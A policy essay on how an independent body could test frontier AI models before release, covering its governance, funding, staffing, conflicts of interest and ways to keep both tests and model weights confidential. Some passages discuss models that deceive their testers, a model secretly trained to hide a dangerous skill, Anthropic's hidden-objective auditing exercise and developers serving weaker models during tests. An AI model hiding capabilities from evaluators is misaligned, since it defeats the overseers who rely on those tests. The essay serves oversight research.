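The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know this work well, but their employers could also become accredited auditors. Making the supervisor a nonprofit wouldn't protect its head from removal. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission removed the chairman of the PCAOB, a nonprofit it oversees.

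### A body that the industry founds and pays for

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the US belongs to INPO and helps pay for it. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks to watch how it operates. The team includes staff from other companies' plants. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but the companies' chief executives learn how each other's plants scored at an annual meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

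The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, can't shut a plant down. During the 1980s it repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but management didn't fix the problems. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the plant's owner a harsh assessment of its management, and top executives soon left. The case suggests that an industry body can spot a problem early but may need a regulator's backing to get it fixed.

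Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains that the companies cooperated because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant, which gave each company an interest in the others' safety. AI developers have some of the same interest. But most American electricity companies of the time had regional monopolies, so they could show one another their methods without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, so neither would want the other's engineers on an inspection team. An AI version of INPO would therefore need its own permanent inspectors. It would also need legal advice, because competitors that agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law.

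The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) offers a useful precedent for confidentiality. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to refuse a campaign group's request for INPO reports, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and in confidence. An AI evaluation body might be able to share its findings with the government on the same basis.

The Frontier Model Forum would be an obvious founder, since it already brings leading developers together. But its report on third-party assessment leaves developers to decide when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment goes, which falls well short of regular inspection. An industry body would also keep its secret tests on behalf of the companies it tests, as Epoch AI did with the problems that OpenAI owned. Its members could appoint a sympathetic head, and any member that disliked the tests could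 leave.

### An international body or network

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites. It would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes and check whether each country's rules for frontier developers met common standards. Countries whose rules fell short could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield admits that the nuclear system took decades to build. He was also writing in 2024, before the US government built its own classified tests and asked developers to withhold models from Britain. An agency with the power to demand an unreleased American model seems unlikely to exist soon.

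Countries could more easily agree to recognise one another's results. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a system like this for chemicals since 1981. Its members accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed agreed methods, so companies don't have to repeat the tests in every country. Under a similar agreement for AI, fewer teams would need access to each unreleased model.

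But the OECD's test methods are public. With secret tests, a country would have to trust results from questions it hadn't seen, or ask for copies and increase the risk of a leak. Developers might also take their models to the most lenient member. As a partial remedy, all the members could test the same older model and recognise only those testers whose findings roughly agreed.

### Dividing the work between several bodies

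Kalkar and colleagues would have separate groups set the rules, apply them and pay for the work. Legislators would decide which systems need evaluation, and a standards body would write the requirements. One public or private body would designate IVOs and review their work. A separately governed fund would collect companies' fees and assign the evaluators. The IVOs would evaluate the systems, and an arbitration authority would make binding decisions when a company refused to share information.

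One proposal for independent verification organizations (IVOs) includes a process for settling access that is worth copying. Before testing starts, the IVO writes a plan that identifies the model version, the methods and the information it needs. The body that designated the IVO checks that the request is proportionate. A company that objects has to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator decides if the two sides can't agree. If information is still missing, the IVO can report that it had insufficient evidence, so a company can't pass by withholding information.

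The findings would be "evidence, not verdicts", and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide how to act on them. Evaluators would therefore not have to weigh a model's commercial value against its risks. But most of the supporting bodies don't exist yet, and disputes could use up the time for testing. If an evaluator has 20 business days to test a model, a dispute that takes an arbitrator two weeks to settle would use up half of them.

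They also don't assign anyone to guard secret tests. A split form of the evaluation body could give that job to a public custodian:

1. The custodian commissions the tests, stores them on secure computers and chooses a licensed evaluator for each model.
2. The developer gives the evaluator access to the model. The evaluator runs the tests on the custodian's computers and can't take copies away.
3. The evaluator sends its findings to a regulator, which compares them with a published capability threshold and decides on release.

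Every developer would then face the same tests. Evaluators couldn't win business by writing easier questions, and the regulator couldn't change a question to get the answer it wanted.

The division would be less clear in practice. Thurnherr and colleagues explain that evaluators may need to know a lot about how a test was developed to interpret its results, and that some elicitation methods have to be worked out for each model. The custodian would therefore have to show many of the tasks to outsiders. The three bodies could also blame one another if a dangerous model were released.

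The table shows how each form would probably work. The details would depend on the law that created it.

| Form | Who can dismiss its head? | Can it compel access? | Can it receive classified material? | Can developers choose a lenient rival? | How fast can it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government office** | A minister or senior official | Only if a law gives the department that power | Yes | No, but under a voluntary system they can refuse testing | Can start within months |
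| **Statutory agency** | The government, on limited grounds where courts uphold the limits | Yes, if its statute allows | Yes | No | Takes years to create, then can set deadlines |
| **Licensed private evaluators** | Their own boards, though the state can withdraw a licence | Only if a law obliges developers to cooperate | Some cleared staff can, within limits | Yes, unless someone else assigns the evaluator | Can hire quickly, but licensing takes time |
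| **Industry body** | A board that its members control | Only under its membership contract | Only if a government clears its staff | Yes, by leaving or not joining | Can start quickly if rivals agree |
| **International body or network** | Member governments | Only if members require it by law | Only what members agree to share | Yes, if some members have easier tests | Slow to create; recognising results could save time later |
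| **Custodian, evaluators and regulator** | Each body has its own head, and a statute can protect the two public ones | Yes, if the regulator's statute allows | The custodian can, and so can cleared evaluators | No, if the custodian assigns the evaluator | Slow to create, and handovers may delay tests |

The split form is the most independent and the statutory agency is simpler, but both require legislation. A government office is the only form that can start soon with classified tests. A government could open one now and later move its tests to an independent custodian, as long as the office keeps them in a form that others can run.

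### Should the body test only for catastrophic risks?

The Illinois law and both federal proposals focus on catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues object that this neglects much more common harms. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. These organisations need to know what happens when they use a model for a particular task. The same model might draft emails or screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent evaluation.

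They also worry that a narrow focus lets developers set the agenda. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent" catastrophic risk, such as a biological weapon or cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That condition would be very hard to meet, because a test before release can show that a model would help with an attack but can hardly show that an attack is imminent.

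The objection is persuasive, although two of the authors run a project that does the kind of real-world testing they recommend. Brundage and colleagues also want a broader remit covering errors that harm users, data theft, and social effects such as addiction and self-harm.

There is still a good case for limiting this body to catastrophic risks, because keeping tests secret before release is much more valuable for those risks than for most everyday harms. Discrimination in hiring, for example, depends on how an employer uses a model, which no tester can fully observe before release. Researchers can study it afterwards with public methods, and a company can withdraw the product and compensate people. A model's help with a biological weapon, by contrast, might do irreversible damage the first time someone uses it, and publishing a realistic test could itself help an attacker.

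Specialists in weapons and cyberattacks are also scarce, and they wouldn't be the right people to assess hiring software. Kalkar and colleagues themselves cite a survey in which respondents found IVOs most useful where harm is severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight falls short. A broad remit would also bring the body into arguments about political bias and acceptable speech, giving ministers more reasons to interfere.

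The legislature should define the narrow remit, so that developers don't choose which dangers count. Other evaluators can examine common harms in the products where they occur. Each report should also list the risks the body didn't test, because people may otherwise take a good result on weapons as evidence that a model is safe for children.

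## Who would pay for it and who would work there?

A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can hire a different one next time, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be. The best-known example is credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks bundled home loans into securities and paid a rating agency to grade them. Kalkar and colleagues describe how securities full of risky mortgages got top grades because banks could shop around. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that rating.

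Bad forecasting explains some of this, since most people misjudged the housing market. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest financial incentives also mattered. One found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the business-minded team that issued them. The other compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors. The ratings differed most where the agency that charged companies probably had more business to lose.

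### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Duflo and colleagues also tested a remedy in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's air and water.

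The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a dishonest auditor, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, some auditors were probably inventing their readings. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants outside the reform paid about 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200).

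The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
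- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors.

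Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, though this result is weaker than the effect on honesty. Most of the drop came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, on plants only slightly over the limit, so those plants had little reason to clean up. The estimate is also sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

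We can't tell which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced three of them together. The accuracy bonus came later, and reported pollution jumped when it began, which suggests the bonus helped.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat already had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a licence, and its auditors still misreported on a large scale. American states that plan to license or register AI evaluators but let developers choose among them could face the same problem. The experiment also suggests that the same people can do honest or dishonest work depending on who hires them and whether anyone checks it.

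The repeat checks are harder to copy in AI testing. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but a model's score depends on how well the testers draw out its abilities, and nobody knows the true figure. A second team could rerun a sample of tests on the same checkpoint, which would expose invented or careless results. A much higher score on a dangerous skill would show that the first result was too low, but if the second team got the same low score, both teams might have missed something.

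Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while very few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make biological weapons. Gujarat's pollution regulator could also close a plant, whereas an honest report on an AI model may change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it.

Finally, the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how to make the companies pay.

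### Taxes, fees and donations

Taxpayers fund both of the main government testers. CAISI's budget for the 2026 fiscal year was $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year government loan. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million.

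Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press's comparison implies that the institute receives roughly $80 million a year, which is consistent with Transformer's funding ratio. Britain's technology department, DSIT, reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 models.

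If taxes fund the body, developers can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere, but politicians gain power over it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. Supporters say this could bring CAISI more influence and money. It could also make awkward results harder to publish. The British institute is moving closer to the centre of government too. In July a minister said it would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported.

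A legislature could make the developers pay instead. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) reviews of their products. A company can't take its drug to a more lenient American regulator, so the fee doesn't create the credit-rating problem. But Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry, which has pushed for faster reviews. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two co-authors found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. An AI evaluation body should be wary of fees that come with a promised turnaround time.

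In the United States, public companies must pay a fee to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that inspects their auditors, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. A similar system for AI would fund oversight of the evaluators but leave a conflict of interest, because developers would still choose and pay the evaluators who test their models.

Kalkar and colleagues' pooled fund comes much closer to the Gujarat design. Developers would pay compulsory fees in advance, scaled to the work their models required. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and a committee would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of work without access to the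 findings. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto those tests.

The body would not pay evaluators more for finding more failures, which is sensible because that would reward false alarms. The Gujarat bonus avoided this problem by rewarding accuracy, whether or not auditors reported a problem.

The fund's weak point is that a few companies would provide nearly all of its money. If one large developer refused to pay, went bankrupt or moved abroad, the fund could lose a big share of its income. It would need enough in reserve to survive a long court case. Nobody has built such a fund for AI yet, and developers sometimes pay evaluators directly. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluators' work, though Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture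 also helps large companies adopt Anthropic's models, so the evaluation fee is not its only financial interest in Anthropic.

Donations can let the body avoid direct payment from developers, and they don't require a new law. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, CNBC reported, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It had fewer than 50 full-time staff and took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face attack. Still, $71 million is less than the British institute receives in a year, and donors can lose interest. Some wealthy potential donors also own shares in AI companies, so the body would have to check its donors as well as its staff for conflicts of interest.

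Developers could fund the body with a donation that they can't take back. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta can't withdraw that money if it dislikes a ruling, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

Compulsory fees set by a formula seem the best main source of income for a public evaluation body. Some tax money should pay for writing tests, because the body needs them before it can charge for testing. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a precedent for combining public and industry money. The US government and the vehicle industry fund it jointly, and separate committees review its research independently of both funders.

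### How many people would it need?

One full assessment needs software engineers, statisticians, specialists in each dangerous field, people who know how models deceive their testers, and someone who can write a report that officials understand. Evaluators rarely publish how many hours a test takes, so the figures below are rough assumptions for one frontier model, from preparation to final report.

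| Work | People | Weeks each | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation and software engineering | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Autonomy and deception | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Safeguards | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Statistics and reading what the model did | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Leading the assessment and writing the report | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Security and dealing with the developer | 1 | 5 | 5 |
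| **Total** | **19** | | **100** |

Assessing ten models a year would take 1,000 person-weeks. If each person works 42 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training, and spends two-thirds of that time on assessments, they contribute 28 weeks each, so the body would need about 36 assessors. It would also need 15 people to write and check tests, 10 to run secure computers and 12 for management, legal work and administration, for a total staff of 73.

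That total assumes a steady flow of models. If models arrive at random and each assessment takes six weeks, three or more assessments will overlap about 11% of the time, and 36 assessors are two short of filling two teams of 19. Launches probably cluster more than random arrivals would, because developers respond to each other's releases. The body would therefore need about 20 more people it could call on at short notice.

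An estimate of 70 to 90 people for ten thorough assessments looks reasonable from a rough comparison with the British institute, which has tested about a dozen models a year since it opened. The institute's technical staff has grown to more than 100 people, who also do a lot of other research. A body that tested for fewer risks could be much smaller.

A staff of 73 would cost about $26 million a year, at an average of $350,000 per employee including benefits and office space. Computing, laboratory trials and outside experts would add $10 million, bringing the annual budget to $36 million, or $3.6 million per model. The total is more than three times CAISI's annual appropriation but less than half of the British institute's budget. It is also small relative to the tens of billions of dollars that the companies have raised.

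### Pay and security clearance

Staff would be harder to find than money. Most US civil servants can't earn a basic salary above about $200,000, while leading developers have advertised research jobs at over $300,000 plus shares. The British institute has offered senior researchers up to about £145,000. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

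A body outside the civil service could pay more. Doubling the average cost of an employee to $700,000 would raise the budget in the example to about $61 million. Developers could afford to cover that through fees, but a legislature might find it hard to defend such salaries to voters. The British institute's growth suggests that some specialists will accept lower pay for work they think is important.

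Kratsios wants talented people to come for "tours of duty". This would keep the body's knowledge of frontier models current, but the highest US security clearances can take many months. If one takes eight months, someone on a two-year tour will spend a third of it waiting to see classified tests. The US also rarely gives foreign citizens access to classified material, which rules out many good AI researchers. The body could reduce these problems by clearing a reserve of specialists in advance and keeping as much of the work as possible unclassified.

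Short tours also give evaluators who hope to work for a company like OpenAI a reason not to annoy it. A cooling-off period reduces this temptation by making people wait before they can join a company they have tested. American law already makes members of a company's audit team wait a year before they can take a top financial job there. But a long wait will put off the people the body most wants to hire. The body could budget to keep paying them during the wait, as some banks do when traders leave.

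### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026, CAISI hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as its director. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been in a bitter dispute with the administration. Mitchell's sources in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) said instead that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department chose someone else, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

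His replacement, Chris Fall, has a doctorate in neuroscience and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science (Financial Express, *Who is Chris Fall?*). He had apparently never worked at a frontier developer. He resigned in July, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

Burns's appointment raised a legitimate concern about conflicts of interest, because the head of a testing office approves reports that can cost a former employer a lot of money, and may have friends or shares there. But that concern should have applied to OpenAI as well, and reports of his removal mention only Anthropic. It should also have come up before he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which seems a more plausible explanation than concern about conflicts of interest.

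Recusal, or standing aside from decisions about a particular company, is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, but it works much better for staff than for a director. CAISI had agreements with only a handful of developers, and a director who stood aside from both OpenAI and Anthropic would have missed much of its most important work. An evaluation body could therefore choose a director without recent ties to any developer and have a chief scientist with such ties work under the director, subject to recusal rules. It should publish the rules before it advertises the jobs, so that a government can't invent an objection to someone it dislikes.

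### Shares and friendships

Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators must stand aside if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company they are testing. That isn't strict enough for frontier AI, because someone with Anthropic shares could gain from a report that delays an OpenAI model. The body should ban direct holdings in any frontier developer, along with options and promises of future shares. This could be expensive for recruits, because employees of a private company can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. The body could give them a deadline to sell and keep them off assessments until they have done so.

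Evaluators also shouldn't sell advice on fixing the problems they find. US law already stops auditors from selling some other services to the companies they audit, because those contracts can be worth more than the audit.

Friendships are much harder to regulate. Frontier AI is a small field in which people share houses, marry each other and move between the same few employers. Evaluators can declare close relationships and stay off the related assessments, but a body that excluded everyone with a friend at OpenAI might have few experts left.

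These friendships are also a source of useful information. OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them said they believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an evaluation body should give developers' employees an official, protected way to talk to it, so that they don't have to risk their jobs by messaging a friend.

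### Borrowing staff from the companies

A body that can't hire enough specialists may be tempted to borrow them from developers, and American aviation shows the danger. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf, because they know the aircraft and the agency can't afford enough engineers of its own. Around the time of the 737 MAX accidents, about 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that did this work. They stayed on Boeing's payroll, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

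The FAA delegated more and more of its checks on the 737 MAX to Boeing, including the assessment of new flight-control software called MCAS. In October 2018 and March 2019, the software responded to a faulty sensor by forcing a plane's nose down, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing employees with FAA authority had failed to pass important information to the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

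Delegation had worked fairly well for a long time, and flying became much safer while the FAA relied on it. It failed badly when the Boeing employees doing checks for the FAA depended on Boeing for their careers and the FAA had too few engineers to review their work. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each employee who does delegated work and by penalising managers who interfere with them.

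This is another reason for an AI evaluation body to take advice on elicitation from a developer's staff but not let them run the tests or judge the results. Those staff also shouldn't see private test tasks, because they will go back to the developer afterwards. Secondments from universities, weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies are safer. A standing group like CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce could supply extra people in busy months.

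### Testing the testers

Rules about money and friendships can't show whether an evaluator is competent. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing from forensic science the use of blind proficiency tests, in which a laboratory receives a made-up case among its real ones and doesn't know which is which.

An AI version could use an openly available model that someone has secretly trained to have a dangerous skill and to hide it. The evaluators would receive the model through an ordinary API, under an invented name, and the organisers would see whether they found the skill. This would also provide a known right answer, which the Gujarat bonus needs and real assessments lack. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025, though the participants knew it was an exercise. It trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find the objective. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which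 had only API access like most outside evaluators, did not.

The disguise might be hard to keep up, because experienced evaluators may recognise a familiar model from its style, and the best open models are weaker than frontier models. A developer could lend a modified version of an unreleased model, but then the developer would know about the test. Two such exercises a year would take about a fifth as much staff time as the ten real assessments, unless the body ran shorter versions covering one field at a time.

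## How can the tests and the model both stay confidential?

To run a test, the model and the tasks have to be on the same computers, and whoever controls a computer can normally read everything on it. Larkfield, the invented developer, won't hand over the weights of its model Heron, because anyone with a copy could run the model, sell it or train away its safeguards, and the evaluation body won't share its tasks because Larkfield could train Heron on them.

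Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define a mutual privacy problem as one where the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide, and the developer needs something the evaluator wants to hide.

The definition is useful because the overlap is smaller than it looks. Larkfield needs to know that the evaluators are staying within agreed limits and protecting its secrets. Reading their prompts is the easiest way to check, but if Larkfield can get that assurance another way, the tasks can stay hidden.

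### Who could leak what

Tasks can leak through Larkfield's logs, through an engineer who reads the prompts while fixing a fault, or through the contractors who wrote the tasks. If the body uses another company's model to grade Heron's answers, that company receives the tasks too. If Heron has internet access during a test, it may also paste a task into a search engine.

Larkfield's secrets can leak through the evaluators, who may test a rival's model next month and, however careful they are, will remember what they have seen. Test results can also reveal secrets. If Heron suddenly does much better on one narrow kind of task, a competitor may guess what Larkfield trained it on. The time Heron takes to answer may hint at its size. A detailed list of the tasks Heron failed reveals confidential information about both the tests and the model.

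### Sending the tasks to the developer

Most outside testing is done through an API, and the developer promises not to log the tasks. If Larkfield makes this promise, the evaluators can send Heron the tasks and grade its answers on their own machines. Larkfield has to trust the evaluators not to misuse Heron, but it doesn't have to give them the weights.

The evaluators have to trust the promise. Some developers offer customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues say it isn't clear whether evaluators get it or whether anyone could verify it. Isaac, Messing and Lum wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (August 2026) that no-logging rules and contracts had long kept outsiders' test prompts confidential. That may well be true, but an outsider can't check it. Trask, Messing and colleagues point out in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that a company can also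 break the promise by accident, if test data ends up in a later training run.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI tested roughly 30 frontier models on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it built with the US government's testing office. If a body sent a secret test suite to that many models through their developers' APIs, one careless developer could expose it.

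The evaluators must also trust that the model behind the API is the right one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could cheat its customers, such as substituting a smaller model, compressing the weights or skipping layers. Song is worried about companies doing this to save money, but a weaker model would also look safer on a test of dangerous skills. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

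### Is the evaluator's privacy the neglected half?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals for better outside testing protect only the developer. One early design required the model's owner to read and approve all of the evaluator's code. Others used cryptography to protect the model but assumed that its owner could watch the whole audit. The paper attributes this partly to bargaining power, since testing is voluntary and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. In September 2026, NPR likewise described a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and developers. Bucknall and colleagues add that a badly written law could give evaluators too much power and leave models poorly protected.

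Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to keeping tests confidential. The first is that the public should be able to scrutinise evaluations. They reply that an accreditation body could inspect the evaluators instead, and that less sensitive tests could be more open. The second is that secrecy makes tests worse. After an early audit by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model and accept that the evaluators will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knows.

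I think there is a cheaper answer to the second objection.

The developer and the evaluators can use retired or sample tasks to work out how to get the best performance from the model. The evaluators can then apply what they learned to the secret tasks.

### Sending the model to the evaluator

NIST takes the opposite approach to testing face recognition software. It publishes the exact commands the software must accept. A vendor compiles its algorithm into code that a computer can run but people can't easily read, tries it on sample images and sends it to NIST. NIST checks that the software behaves the same way on its own machines, runs it on photographs that no vendor has seen, and publishes the error rates. The vendor has to trust NIST not to copy or reverse-engineer its software, and NIST has to trust that the vendor sells the same software it submitted.

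This protects the tests very well, and it is the obvious choice for models whose weights anyone can download. Handing over a closed frontier model is harder and riskier than handing over a face recognition program, which fits on an ordinary server and whose vendor would soon replace a stolen version. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 GPUs (the processors that run AI models) with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. A thief who copied it would have a product that was very expensive to train. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

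### Meeting in a guarded room

Neither side would have to send anything if the evaluators brought the tasks to Larkfield's site on an encrypted drive and loaded them onto computers that already hold Heron and have no network connection. After the test, the evaluators would leave with the drive and the agreed results. They would still have to trust that Larkfield's machines hadn't kept a copy of the tasks. To reduce this risk, Larkfield could keep the weights on storage that can't be written to during the test, and let the evaluators take away or destroy every other drive in those computers.

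If the tests took place at the body's site, Larkfield's engineers would bring the machines and guard them. This suits classified tasks, but storage used with classified data normally can't be returned, so Larkfield would have to agree to let it be destroyed.

Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries already use for such visits, including escorts, staff screening, document review rooms, accounts that expire automatically and records of who opened which file. They also recommend giving each evaluator only the information needed for the job. These measures require no new technology, but they take a lot of staff time on both sides, and testing a large model also requires a lot of space.

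### Using a sealed processor

A sealed processor, also called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, encrypts whatever it is working on, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. It creates a new encryption key each time it starts and destroys the key when it stops.

The machine can also prove which program it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. The machine computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the full set of hashes, producing a statement called an attestation. Each side compares the hashes with those it expects and sends nothing unless they all match. If the source code is public and always builds into the same file, either side can rebuild it to confirm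 which code a hash corresponds to.

That still leaves the problem of secret code. Larkfield may not want to show the body how Heron runs, and the body may not want to show Larkfield how it scores answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. A test then runs as follows:

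1. The two sides agree on the test, and one of them rents and starts the sealed machine. Its only extra power is that it can switch the machine off.
2. Both sides check the attestation.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model or test to practise on.
4. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the tasks, along with their partly hidden code.
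5. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
6. The machine runs the test and releases the results to whoever the two sides chose beforehand.

Both sides still have to trust the chip manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is secret, and trust that the rest of the software has no serious flaws. They also have to assume that the manufacturer and the cloud company won't collude.

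Physical access is another weakness. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys from machines that relied on Intel's and AMD's protections. Trask and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that a cloud company couldn't read the data even by inspecting the memory directly. For the most sensitive tests, the sealed machine should sit in a guarded building that the developer doesn't control.

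### What the trials have shown

OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes PySyft, the open-source software that coordinates these steps. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes PySyft's basic routine: a researcher proposes a question, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer. In one trial, described in OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, outsiders used PySyft to examine a private training data set held by the research group EleutherAI. This routine protects the owner's secrets, but it reveals the researcher's question to the owner.

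In 2024 Anthropic and the British institute tried out a method meant to keep both the tests and the model confidential. As a rehearsal, they ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology data set inside a sealed machine. Bucknall and colleagues note that the evaluator could still see the model's architecture.

The pilots that Google announced in August 2026 used a proprietary model and private test prompts. AVERI, a nonprofit institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts, which no model had ever processed, covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.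 According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

The guarantee was weaker than "double-blind" suggests, as Trask and colleagues partly acknowledge, because AVERI still had to place much of its trust in Google. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that signed and checked the attestation. AVERI agreed to go ahead even though it couldn't inspect all of Google's code for running Gemini, because some of it was too hard to rebuild from open-source parts. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the operating system's exact build. Evaluators would get a better guarantee if the developer rented machines from an unrelated cloud company.

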